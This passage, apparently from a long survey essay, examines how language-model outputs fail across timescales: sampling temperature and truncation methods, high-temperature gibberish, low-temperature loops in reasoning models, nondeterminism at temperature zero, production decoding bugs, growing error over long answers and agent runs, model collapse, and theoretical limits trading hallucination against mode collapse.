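| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

This assumes that the software applies temperature before truncating. If it truncates first, temperature can't affect which tokens are kept. In La Rosa's tests, the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at ordinary temperatures.

Top-p and min-p give similar results here, but different ones when the vocabulary is large. In the example with 100,000 unsuitable tokens, the suitable token has a probability of 86 percent at a temperature of 1.5. To reach a total of 95 percent, top-p must include about 64,000 unsuitable tokens. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 removes every token with a probability below 4.3 percent, which leaves only the suitable one. This is a good theoretical argument for using min-p at high temperatures.

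The evidence for min-p is more contentious. The paper that introduced it, by Nguyen and colleagues, reported that min-p scored better than other methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and also had people rate the output. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined the data and found that the paper had left out people's scores for ordinary sampling without truncation, which made up a third of all the scores collected. Nguyen and colleagues later added them to a table but, according to the critique, didn't change their conclusions to match.

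The critique also gave every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings, and La Rosa reports that min-p then had no distinguishable advantage over the other methods. A method often looks better than its rivals when it has been tuned more.

La Rosa's own results partly settle the dispute. Six of the models tested mostly kept their accuracy as the temperature rose. On these, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, no truncation method clearly beat plain sampling. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, though the study was too small to rule out a true gain of up to 9 points. On models that had started to produce gibberish, every truncation method helped. The gains Nguyen and colleagues found may well be real, but they tested at temperatures of 1.5 to 3, and most users would never see those gains because the usual defaults are between 0.6 and 1.0.

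### Disorder at high temperature

La Rosa tested thirteen open models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Each model answered 50 questions from each test three times at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. When sampling without truncation, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10.

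At temperature 1.3, the six fragile models failed to answer more often. The share of responses that ran into the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a wrong answer fell or stayed level. For three of the six, the responses that did reach an answer were about as accurate as greedy decoding on the same questions.

The best evidence that disorder is a separate failure from hallucination is that wrong answers did not become much more common at high temperature. They should have become so if high temperature mainly made models say false things.

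A response can also hit the length limit because it is long-winded, so La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label 152 responses without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. In this sample, all the Llama-3.1-8B responses that hit the limit at temperature 1.3 were degenerate text, while all those that hit it at 0.7 were coherent text that had been cut off.

Ordinary grading can hide the difference between gibberish and a wrong answer. On GSM8K, the grading software looks for a final answer and, if it can't find one, takes the last number in the response. Gibberish usually contains a number, so the software records it as a wrong answer. Anyone who reads only the final score would conclude that the model had become worse at arithmetic.

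Neither size nor age predicts which models are fragile. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, held up well, while Qwen3.5-9B, a larger and newer model from the same developer, was one of the six that collapsed. Post-training seems to matter a good deal. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same base model but different post-training, and Hermes lost 19 points while Llama lost 38. La Rosa can't say which part of post-training is responsible.

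Sampling at the same temperature can ruin one model's text and leave another's intact. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, but training determines how probable they were to begin with. The failure therefore depends partly on what the model has learned, which complicates the definition of randomness as a failure that comes only from the draw.

#### How sharp the threshold is

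To find where the sturdier models fail, La Rosa tested three of the thirteen at temperatures up to 2.0, and counted a model as collapsed once its accuracy fell below half its accuracy at 0.7. All three collapsed, Llama-3.1-8B at the lowest temperature and Gemma-3-12B at the highest. Each collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, where responses are about half as long. This fits the argument about repeated draws, since a longer response has more chances to go wrong.

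The fall can be steep, but the temperature at which it happens depends on the model and the length of the task. The study can't locate that temperature very precisely because it tested nothing between 1.0 and 1.3, and all 50 of its main MMLU-Pro questions were about business. On a second set of questions, drawn from every category, Llama-3.1-8B's performance again dropped much more than that of the two other models tested. The models weren't using their reasoning modes, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

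#### Ordinary temperatures

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 often makes little difference. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four open models on 1,094 knowledge questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. This makes sense if the errors come from missing knowledge, which lowering the temperature can't supply.

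Calculation may be more sensitive to temperature. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. The two Gemma 4 models barely changed, but the others got worse as the temperature rose if they didn't reason first. The weakest, ministral-3, fell from 54 percent to 42. Researchers cited by La Rosa attribute losses in maths at high temperatures to wrong tokens at a few critical positions. A wrong digit can spoil an answer without making the text look disordered, so temperature can also cause factual errors.

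The lowest temperature isn't always the most accurate, especially when the software draws many answers to the same question and combines them. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct did best on maths problems at low temperatures when it had a few attempts, but that higher temperatures could do better when it had many. As temperature increased, accuracy rose to a single peak and then gradually declined. The best temperature range was lowest for the base model and highest for a version trained specifically on maths.

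In principle, each question could have its own best temperature. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) works out the ideal mixture of temperatures for cases where one right answer out of several attempts is enough. The mixture beats a single temperature, but usually not by much if that temperature has been tuned to the number of attempts.

### Loops at low temperature

Too little randomness can also make text lose its structure. In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling and brought wide attention to what they called "neural text degeneration", in which models such as GPT-2 produced generic, repetitive text when the software kept choosing the most probable tokens. The readers in Dou and colleagues' study disliked greedy decoding for much the same reason.

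Loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but they have returned in reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school maths contest, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) at least 20 times.

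Every model looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more often. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of its low-temperature responses, compared with 37 percent for a version with 32 billion. Models also looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the harder problems and 13 percent of those to the easier ones.

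OpenThinker3-1.5B is a small "student" model that learned from the written reasoning of a larger "teacher", QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30 percent of its responses and the teacher in 4 percent. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning.

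One of the researchers' examples is a problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. The student model began well, then started restating how the words were formed, and finally repeated one sentence until the end of the response. When the researchers gave the teacher model the same text up to just before the final loop, it made substantial progress. Both models used greedy decoding, so the difference had to be in the networks.

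#### Why a model gets stuck

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which they tested on small transformers trained to navigate a simple maze. Several paths lead out from the maze's central point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. In the training examples, the walker takes the right step 70 percent of the time and returns to the start 30 percent of the time.

The first mechanism depends on how hard the right step is to learn. Suppose there are five paths and the network can't tell which one leads to the goal. The best it can do in training is to split the 70 percent evenly, which gives each path 14 percent. Going back to the start still has 30 percent, because that step is always the same and is easy to learn. In general, if p is the probability of the easy step and n is the number of options the network can't tell apart, the easy step wins whenever

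p > (1 − p) / n

Greedy decoding then goes back to the start every time, although the training examples usually moved forward. The temperature formula shows how the trap opens:

| Temperature | Chance of going back to the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 30% |

At a temperature of 1, the walker soon leaves the start, but it picks the wrong path four times out of five because the network still hasn't learned the right one. In a maths problem, the easy step might be restating a known fact, and the hard step finding the idea that solves it.

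The second mechanism can occur even when no step is hard. If several next steps are about equally good, small errors in training will make the network assign one of them a slightly higher probability, and it tends to favor the same one whenever a similar choice comes up. Greedy decoding turns that slight difference into the same choice every time. In another AIME problem, the student repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again.

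Repetition also feeds on itself, as it did in the speech models that collapsed in long conversations.

Raising the temperature removes most of the loops, and many developers of reasoning models recommend it for that reason. Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap. Even at high temperatures, the OpenThinker students wrote much longer responses than their teacher, because so many of their steps still made no progress.

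These loops fit the randomness category even worse than the repetition in SCARECROW, because much of the fault is in what the network has learned. The category would make more sense if it covered failures at both ends of the temperature range and were called something like "decoding failure".

### Temperature zero still gives different answers

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, often produces different text from the same prompt, though in theory the text should always be the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why.

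Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the result can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

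A language model does billions of additions for every token, many of them at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the calculations in a typical language model don't depend on which part of the chip finishes first. If a server gets exactly the same set of requests, it produces exactly the same output. The lab concludes that a popular explanation for varying output, that chip timing changes the order of the additions, is mostly wrong.

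But a server rarely gets the same set of requests twice. To save time, it processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up the additions, and so their order. A user's answer can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

The rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens have almost the same score and a small change can reverse their ranking. Once a different token is chosen, the two versions of the text have different contexts and can continue to diverge.

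To see how often this happens, the lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Both continuations are true and coherent. Variation between runs is not a failure in itself, but it makes experiments harder to repeat. It may also account for some of the unreliability that Laban and colleagues still found at a temperature of 0, because tiny differences early in a conversation could easily grow over several messages.

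The problem can be fixed, but the fix makes the model run more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affects their order, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work and reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent. Few users would accept that delay in an ordinary chat, but researchers might.

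The choice of text-generation software can also affect results. La Rosa cites a study that ran three models through five such programs and found that their test scores varied by program, even with greedy decoding.

### Two faults in production

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started giving people nonsense. ForkLog's *Users Report Nonsensical Responses from ChatGPT* describes responses that mixed English, Spanish, Latin and random letters, and others that repeated a single phrase. The responses looked like the result of a very high sampling temperature.

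The cause was a software bug. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a change intended to improve the product led to incorrect calculations on some configurations of the company's chips. The model "chose slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens, so its output made no sense. OpenAI released a fix within a day or so.

Claude had a subtler version of this problem in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server, which made responses worse in ways that were hard to identify. The other two affected how the software chose tokens.

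On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who wrote in English might get a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the response, or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut was supposed to make small errors only among the least probable tokens, where they wouldn't matter, but under some conditions it dropped the most probable one. A low temperature doesn't prevent this. In the example with three tokens, greedy decoding would pick the second most probable token every time. Anthropic had found and patched a related fault at a temperature of 0 in December 2024, and that patch hid the new bug until engineers removed the patch.

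Anthropic's tests missed these faults for weeks, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". So one odd token doesn't always lead to more, at least in a strong model. The bug behind the dropped tokens also appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Both companies' faults fit the definition of randomness better than many high-temperature failures do. Nobody had changed the temperature, and the networks' parameters were fine. The disorder came entirely from the surrounding systems.

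### Noise and guidance in image models

Diffusion models have rough counterparts to these settings. The random element is the starting noise, so the same prompt with different noise gives a different picture, and a user who fixes the noise can usually get nearly the same picture again. The closest thing to temperature is guidance strength, w. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the software exaggerates the difference:

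estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

If the two estimates for one pixel are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance strength of 5 gives 0.7. High guidance is a bit like low temperature, because the pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. Too much guidance produces harsh colours and distorted details, while too little may produce a picture that hardly resembles what the user asked for.

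### Who can still set the temperature

Developers using a company's models used to be able to choose the temperature for each request, but many of the leading models in 2026 no longer allow this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off, and reasoning can't be turned off in two of the models.

| Model | Can a developer set the temperature? |
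|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 | No |
| Open models on the developer's own computer | Yes |

Anthropic has moved in the same direction in stages. In August 2025, its *Release Notes* announced that developers could set either temperature or top-p for Claude Opus 4.1, but not both. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, temperature, top-p and top-k no longer work for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same about Claude Sonnet 5. OpenRouter ignores these settings if a developer includes them. Caylent, a consultancy, expects requests to Opus 4.7 with non-default values to fail with an error, and advises developers to steer the model through the prompt instead.

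When a company removes the temperature setting, the model still samples at random, but the company decides how, and presumably chooses values at which the model is stable. Somebody running Llama-3.1-8B at home can still set the temperature to 1.3 and get gibberish, so a high temperature remains the first thing to check with open models. A developer can't change the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, so if it produces gibberish, the cause is more likely to be a software fault like the ones in 2024 and 2025, or a loop that the model learned in training.

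## When each failure appears

How early a failure can happen is different from how its risk changes over time. A stray Thai word can appear in the first line of a reply, while Ruth Oakshott's second birthplace appeared only after three thousand words. Such examples suggest that randomness and hallucination are immediate and drift is slow, which is partly right but conflates timing with changing risk. Statisticians describe that risk with a hazard rate, the chance of failure at the next step if nothing has failed yet.

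Failures from randomness can appear late in a text even when the risk is the same at every draw, as in the example with 100,000 unsuitable tokens. At a temperature of 1.3, half of all texts would contain an unsuitable token within about 34 draws, but at 1.0 reaching that share would take about 3,400 draws, or several pages.

Drift can't happen in the first sentence, because there is no earlier text to contradict, but it can appear soon after. *Lost in Stories* (2026) measured the distance between a fact in a generated story and the passage that contradicts it. For geography, the average distance was 31 percent of the story, or 3,100 words in a story of 10,000. For confusions of perspective, it was only 4.7 percent, or 470 words. Laban and colleagues' split tasks also went wrong within two messages.

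### Errors within one answer

Hallucination can start immediately, but it often becomes more common as an answer goes on. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had LLaMa2-70B write biographies of 500 people and checked every fact. To see whether the right facts came first, they tried each possible place to split a biography in two and kept the best result:

score = (share of facts right before the split + share wrong after it) / 2

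A biography scores 0.83 if seven of its first eight facts are right and seven of the remaining nine are wrong. The average score was 0.78, but part of that comes from choosing the best split, which raises the score even when the facts are in random order. When compared with shuffled versions, a little over 40 percent of the biographies showed a statistically significant separation between correct and incorrect facts.

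The turning point also tended to come early, falling within the first tenth of the facts in 37 percent of the biographies. Ending each biography exactly at its turning point would have raised accuracy from 45 to 82 percent, but would have removed more than half the correct facts. Spataru and colleagues call the pattern "semantic drift", but their test mostly measures a loss of factuality.

One explanation is that early errors cause later ones. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67 percent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87 percent. A chatbot that wrongly answers that 97 isn't prime might claim that 97 equals 7 × 13, though it would reject that claim if asked about it directly.

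Snowballing seems to matter less in biographies. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5 percent in the shortest to 90.5 percent in the longest. The researchers then put a false detail, such as a wrong birth date, in the first sentence and had the model continue.

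| Percent of facts correct | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1 | 83.0 |
| Second sentence | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8 | 91.2 |

The false detail did almost no harm to the rest of the text. The amount of preceding text didn't matter either, as a section on a person's career was about 92.5 percent correct however much came before it. Accuracy fell when the model had to write more about one topic. Facts about a person's early life and career were 88.3 percent correct when each topic got 200 words, and 86.0 percent when each got 400. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. This would be a serious problem for a text about Oakshott, because a model might have only three facts to use in three thousand words.

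The test with false birth dates has a limit, because little else in a biography depends on the exact day someone was born. A wrong profession would probably cause more later errors. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) examined answers in which one error did lead to others. Replacing the first error with the correct fact reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5 to 48.1 percent, but replacing it with a different false fact helped about as much. So whether the early claim is true may matter less than which particular story it starts. If the researchers selected answers that already contained a chain of errors, a fresh continuation would also tend to have fewer errors whatever it started from.

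Running out of knowledge can't fully explain hallucination in summaries, because the facts are in the source document. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well the source supported each part. For 8,000-token sources, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Scores for human-written summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered.

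Three of the four models in that study got worse towards the end. The exception, Mistral 7B, was often least faithful at the start. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle ones, while Mistral spread its attention evenly. This link between attention and faithfulness is only a correlation, but the result of one remedy fits the idea that long outputs are the problem. When Llama summarized the source in chunks and then merged the results, the faithfulness gap between the last fifth and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0.

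*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of generated texts, but its plotted results cover texts with up to 12 claims, which may be too short for a model to run out of facts. Across these studies, late errors are common enough to expect in a long answer, but a reader who checks only the last page will miss many earlier errors.

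### A hundred steps at 99 percent

Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail. If each step has a 99 percent chance of success, the chance of getting through 100 steps is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes the task about 90 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the task. Real agents can break all three assumptions. For example, an agent that repairs nine out of ten errors can raise its success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent.

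Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard, or risk of failure, is roughly constant for each minute a person would need to do the task. The data came from METR, which tests AI agents on tasks and measures how long people take to do the same work. If the hazard is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 80 percent of 19-minute tasks.

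Ord has since withdrawn this hypothesis and concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. An agent that survives the first hour would then be less likely to fail in the second. But in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026; not the Zhao who studied biographies) argues that METR's success curves can't show this, because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. If half of all tasks carry a 20 percent risk of failure at every step and the other half carry 1 percent, the average risk is 10.5 percent at the first step. Ten steps later, it is 3 percent among the runs still going, because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed. The risk within each task stays the same throughout.

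Running the same task twice gives better evidence. With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard is highest early in a task, the two short runs are riskier because they include the early part twice. If the hazard grows over time, the long run is riskier. Zhao therefore compares how often both runs of a task succeed with how often single runs of longer tasks succeed.

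In METR's older data, the results for all five frontier models were evidence against a constant or falling average hazard. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also warns that the method rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues. Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty, which could produce the same result. It is therefore still unknown whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant, and 37 percent is more a reference point than a forecast. These curves also count every kind of failure, including a lack of skill, so they can't show when drift begins.

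### When agents give in

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) recorded the step at which each agent failed and found that most of the risk was at the beginning. The study adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one point and stop, or keep waiting for two points at the end. The researchers ran 84,540 trials with eight fairly small or old models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

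About 6.2 percent of the agents took the point at the first step. If that risk had stayed constant, only 28 percent would have lasted all 20 steps, but about 82 percent did. The average risk over the remaining steps was therefore about 0.7 percent, roughly a ninth of the risk at the first. The 82 percent figure is based on the paper's total failure rate of 17.6 percent, although the paper's counts work out to 16.6 percent.

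The models and instructions varied, so this fall may have happened because the agents most likely to give in did so first, as with Zhao's hard tasks. It doesn't show that waiting makes an individual agent more reliable. Some agents were told to play a child or to crave the treat, and for them, eating it early could have fit the role.

The agents' explanations offer more direct evidence of lost coherence. Few agents wrote explanations that argued both for waiting and for eating, but the share rose from 0.8 percent among those that gave in early to 2.8 percent among those that gave in late.

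Failures may also come in clusters. In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pendyala used software to sort stretches of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations by risk. High-risk stretches lasted 3.8 turns on average, compared with the 1.5 expected if turns were independent. In one analysis, failure followed within the next three turns in 89 percent of high-risk cases and 38 percent of low-risk ones. The evidence is weak because another model labeled the failures, marking nearly half of all replies, and people checked only samples of its labels. Hard conversations could also produce such clusters without one bad reply causing the next.

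### Bursts and plateaus

Some changes build up unevenly. *SENTINEL* (2025) tracked emotional tone in essays, reviews and news across five language models and found that it moved in bursts, sometimes correcting itself and sometimes getting worse partway through. Negative texts were especially likely to become neutral over time. A test that compared only the first and last versions could miss most of these changes. If a text's tone became three points gloomier and then moved three points back, the test would show no change, even though a reader would have noticed the shift midway.

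Drift could also level off if something keeps pulling the model back. Suppose each message pushes a chatbot one unit away from its usual behaviour, and each reply first removes a fifth of the distance that has already built up. The distance then approaches a limit:

limit = push per message / share removed each time = 1 / 0.2 = 5

Without the correction, the distance would be 100 units after 100 messages. After three messages, it would be 2.4 units with the correction and 3 without it, so a short test could hardly distinguish a plateau from endless drift. Lu and colleagues found that a chatbot's persona depends mostly on the latest message, which is compatible with a plateau as long as users' requests don't keep getting stranger.

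A model can stop getting more erratic without recovering. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The smallest networks stopped getting more erratic after a while because they could no longer follow the path and stalled.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* mainly concerns how errors vary when the same model attempts the same task many times. It uses a standard formula from statistics:

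error = bias² + variance

Bias is what the model gets wrong on average, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. A chatbot that wrongly puts Oakshott's birth in Aberdeen every time has a bias, while one that names a different town each time has high variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It measures inconsistency between runs, so it isn't the same as drift.

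For a pass-or-fail test of a computer program, the arithmetic is simple:

| Share of runs that pass | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

With a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. A high value therefore means only that a model's remaining errors are unpredictable, not that the model is bad.

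The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still much less consistent, but about as accurate on average.

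This doesn't prove that extra reasoning causes inconsistency. With a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may mean the model is stuck. Averaging many attempts also reduced the variance, in proportion to the number of attempts. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting a file.

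Larger models became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier. Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they warn that badly specified training goals could make bias the main source of error.

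One objection is that error-incoherence merges at least three distinct failures, each of which would need a different fix. An agent may read a safety warning early on and no longer use it thousands of tokens later. It may never look for the warning, even though one question would have revealed it. Or it may take the warning into account and act badly anyway. Repeating the warning just before the decision could identify the first kind of failure, and prompting the agent to look for more information could identify the second. Any failures that persisted through both tests would belong to the third.

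The distinction is useful, and only the fading warning is clearly drift. The objection's further prediction, that this kind of failure explains most of the rise with length, is less convincing. Multiple-choice questions don't require looking anything up, and if fading information were the main cause, a larger reasoning budget should have made the models less consistent. Also, if an agent always misjudged the same warning, its errors would count mostly as bias, not variance.

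### Training runs and generations of models

Mimicry begins during training. When Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on their larger datasets, the models started producing copies long after they had learned to generate good images. Once a model has memorized a text, a copy can appear in the first sentence of a reply.

The slowest failure, model collapse, develops over several generations of models. Developers train each model on the previous one's output, and quality degrades. Shumailov and colleagues describe an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, and a later one, in which the models confuse concepts and lose most of their variety. In one experiment, a ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

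Rare cases disappear first because a sample can easily miss them. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about lichens, and the next model trains on 1,000 documents that the current one wrote. The chance that none of them is about lichens is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, later generations have no examples from which to relearn the subject. A topic that fills a tenth of the documents is almost certain to survive. Average test scores may rise early on, so developers can easily overlook the loss.

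Sampling settings can speed up the narrowing. If 70 percent of biographies open with a birth and 30 percent with a discovery, a temperature of 0.5 changes the shares to about 84 and 16 percent. If each new model learns those shares exactly and developers use the same temperature again, discoveries fall to about 3 percent in the next generation and 0.1 percent in the one after that. Ford's *From Scaling Laws to Agentic Grounding* describes a similar trade-off in a survey of earlier work. Models trained only on synthetic data got much worse within about ten generations unless developers selected the better outputs, but this selection can also speed up the narrowing.

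Keeping some real data in each generation's training set can keep error from growing indefinitely. Suppose each generation adds one unit of error, and a fifth of its training data is real. The real data contains none of the inherited error, so a fifth of that error drops out each time, and the total levels off at five units, as it did for the drifting chatbot. With no real data, the total keeps growing. This is a simplification, but experiments also show that models avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside human data instead of replacing it.

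Accumulating data is closer to what developers do than replacing it, since older web text remains available. But accumulation protects only what the real data contains, and human text becomes harder to identify as generated text spreads. Ford notes that the main experiments used older models, so it is unclear how soon current ones would collapse. Post-training can also narrow a model's output without any synthetic data, so uniform output alone isn't evidence of model collapse.

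| Timescale | Failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Randomness, as a single out-of-place token | Strong: it follows from the sampling formula, and software faults have produced it |
| One answer | Hallucination from the first sentence | Strong |
| One answer | More hallucination towards the end | Moderate: several studies find it, with exceptions, and the cause is disputed |
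| A few messages or a long conversation | Drift | Strong that it happens, weak on whether it grows, comes in bursts or levels off |
| A long agent run | Failures of any kind | Strong that longer tasks fail more often, weak on how the risk changes within a task |
| A long agent run | Less consistent errors between runs | Moderate: the pattern is broad, but the cause is unknown |
| One training run | Mimicry, as stored copies | Strong for small image models, less certain for the timing in large language models |
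| Successive generations | Loss of rare cases, then of variety | Strong when all the data is synthetic, weak as a forecast for mixed data |

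## How reducing one failure can increase another

A remedy for one failure can make another worse. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes an extreme case, a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model". Such a model never hallucinates, but it is useless. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely when a generator has to give up variety to avoid errors. The trade-offs in practice are less clear-cut, and better methods have already reduced some of them.

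### A game with two candidates

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) treats generation as a game between an adversary and a generator. Both know a list of candidate languages, where a "language" is any infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must output a string that the adversary hasn't revealed, and it isn't told whether that string is valid. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its strings belong to the chosen language.

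To win, a generator only has to be valid, which means it produces no strings outside the true language. Breadth is how much of that language it covers. A string outside the language corresponds to a hallucination, and low breadth corresponds to mode collapse.

Suppose there are two candidates, the even numbers and all the whole numbers, and the adversary has revealed 2, 8 and 14.

| Generator's choice | If the truth is the even numbers | If the truth is all whole numbers |
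|---|---|---|
| Even numbers only | Valid and broad | Valid, but misses every odd number |
| Any whole number | Broad, but half its range is invalid | Valid and broad |

Even numbers are the safe choice because they belong to both candidate sets, but the dilemma is temporary. If the true set is all whole numbers, the adversary must eventually reveal an odd one, and the generator can then use the full range. If no odd number ever appears, the true set is the even numbers. The dilemma is also temporary for any other finite list of candidates.

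Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every countable list of languages, some generator can succeed. A list is countable if its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends. The result is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that identification, which means working out which language is the true one, is impossible for most interesting lists.

The generator drops every candidate language that lacks a revealed string. Among the remaining candidates, it finds those contained in every remaining candidate earlier in the list, and generates from the last one it has found. The true language eventually becomes a permanent member of this group, and every later member is contained in it, so the output is valid from then on. But the generator cannot detect when this has happened, so it keeps moving to smaller candidates and may end up producing only a small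 part of the true language.

### Covering everything is usually impossible

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better generator could avoid this loss. Kalavasis and colleagues show that it usually can't under a demanding definition of breadth. They train a generator on random samples from the true language and call it broad if it can eventually output every valid string it hasn't seen. If a generator were both valid and broad, the set of strings it can output would match the unseen part of the language exactly.

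"On the Limits of Language Generation: Trade-Offs Between Hallucination and Mode Collapse" proves that if no algorithm can use examples to identify which language in a list is the true one, then no model that writes one token at a time can learn to produce every string in that language and no others. The proof is by contradiction. A program can always check whether such a model could output a given string. If the model's possible outputs matched the true language exactly, enough of these checks would show which candidate it was, so identification would be possible.

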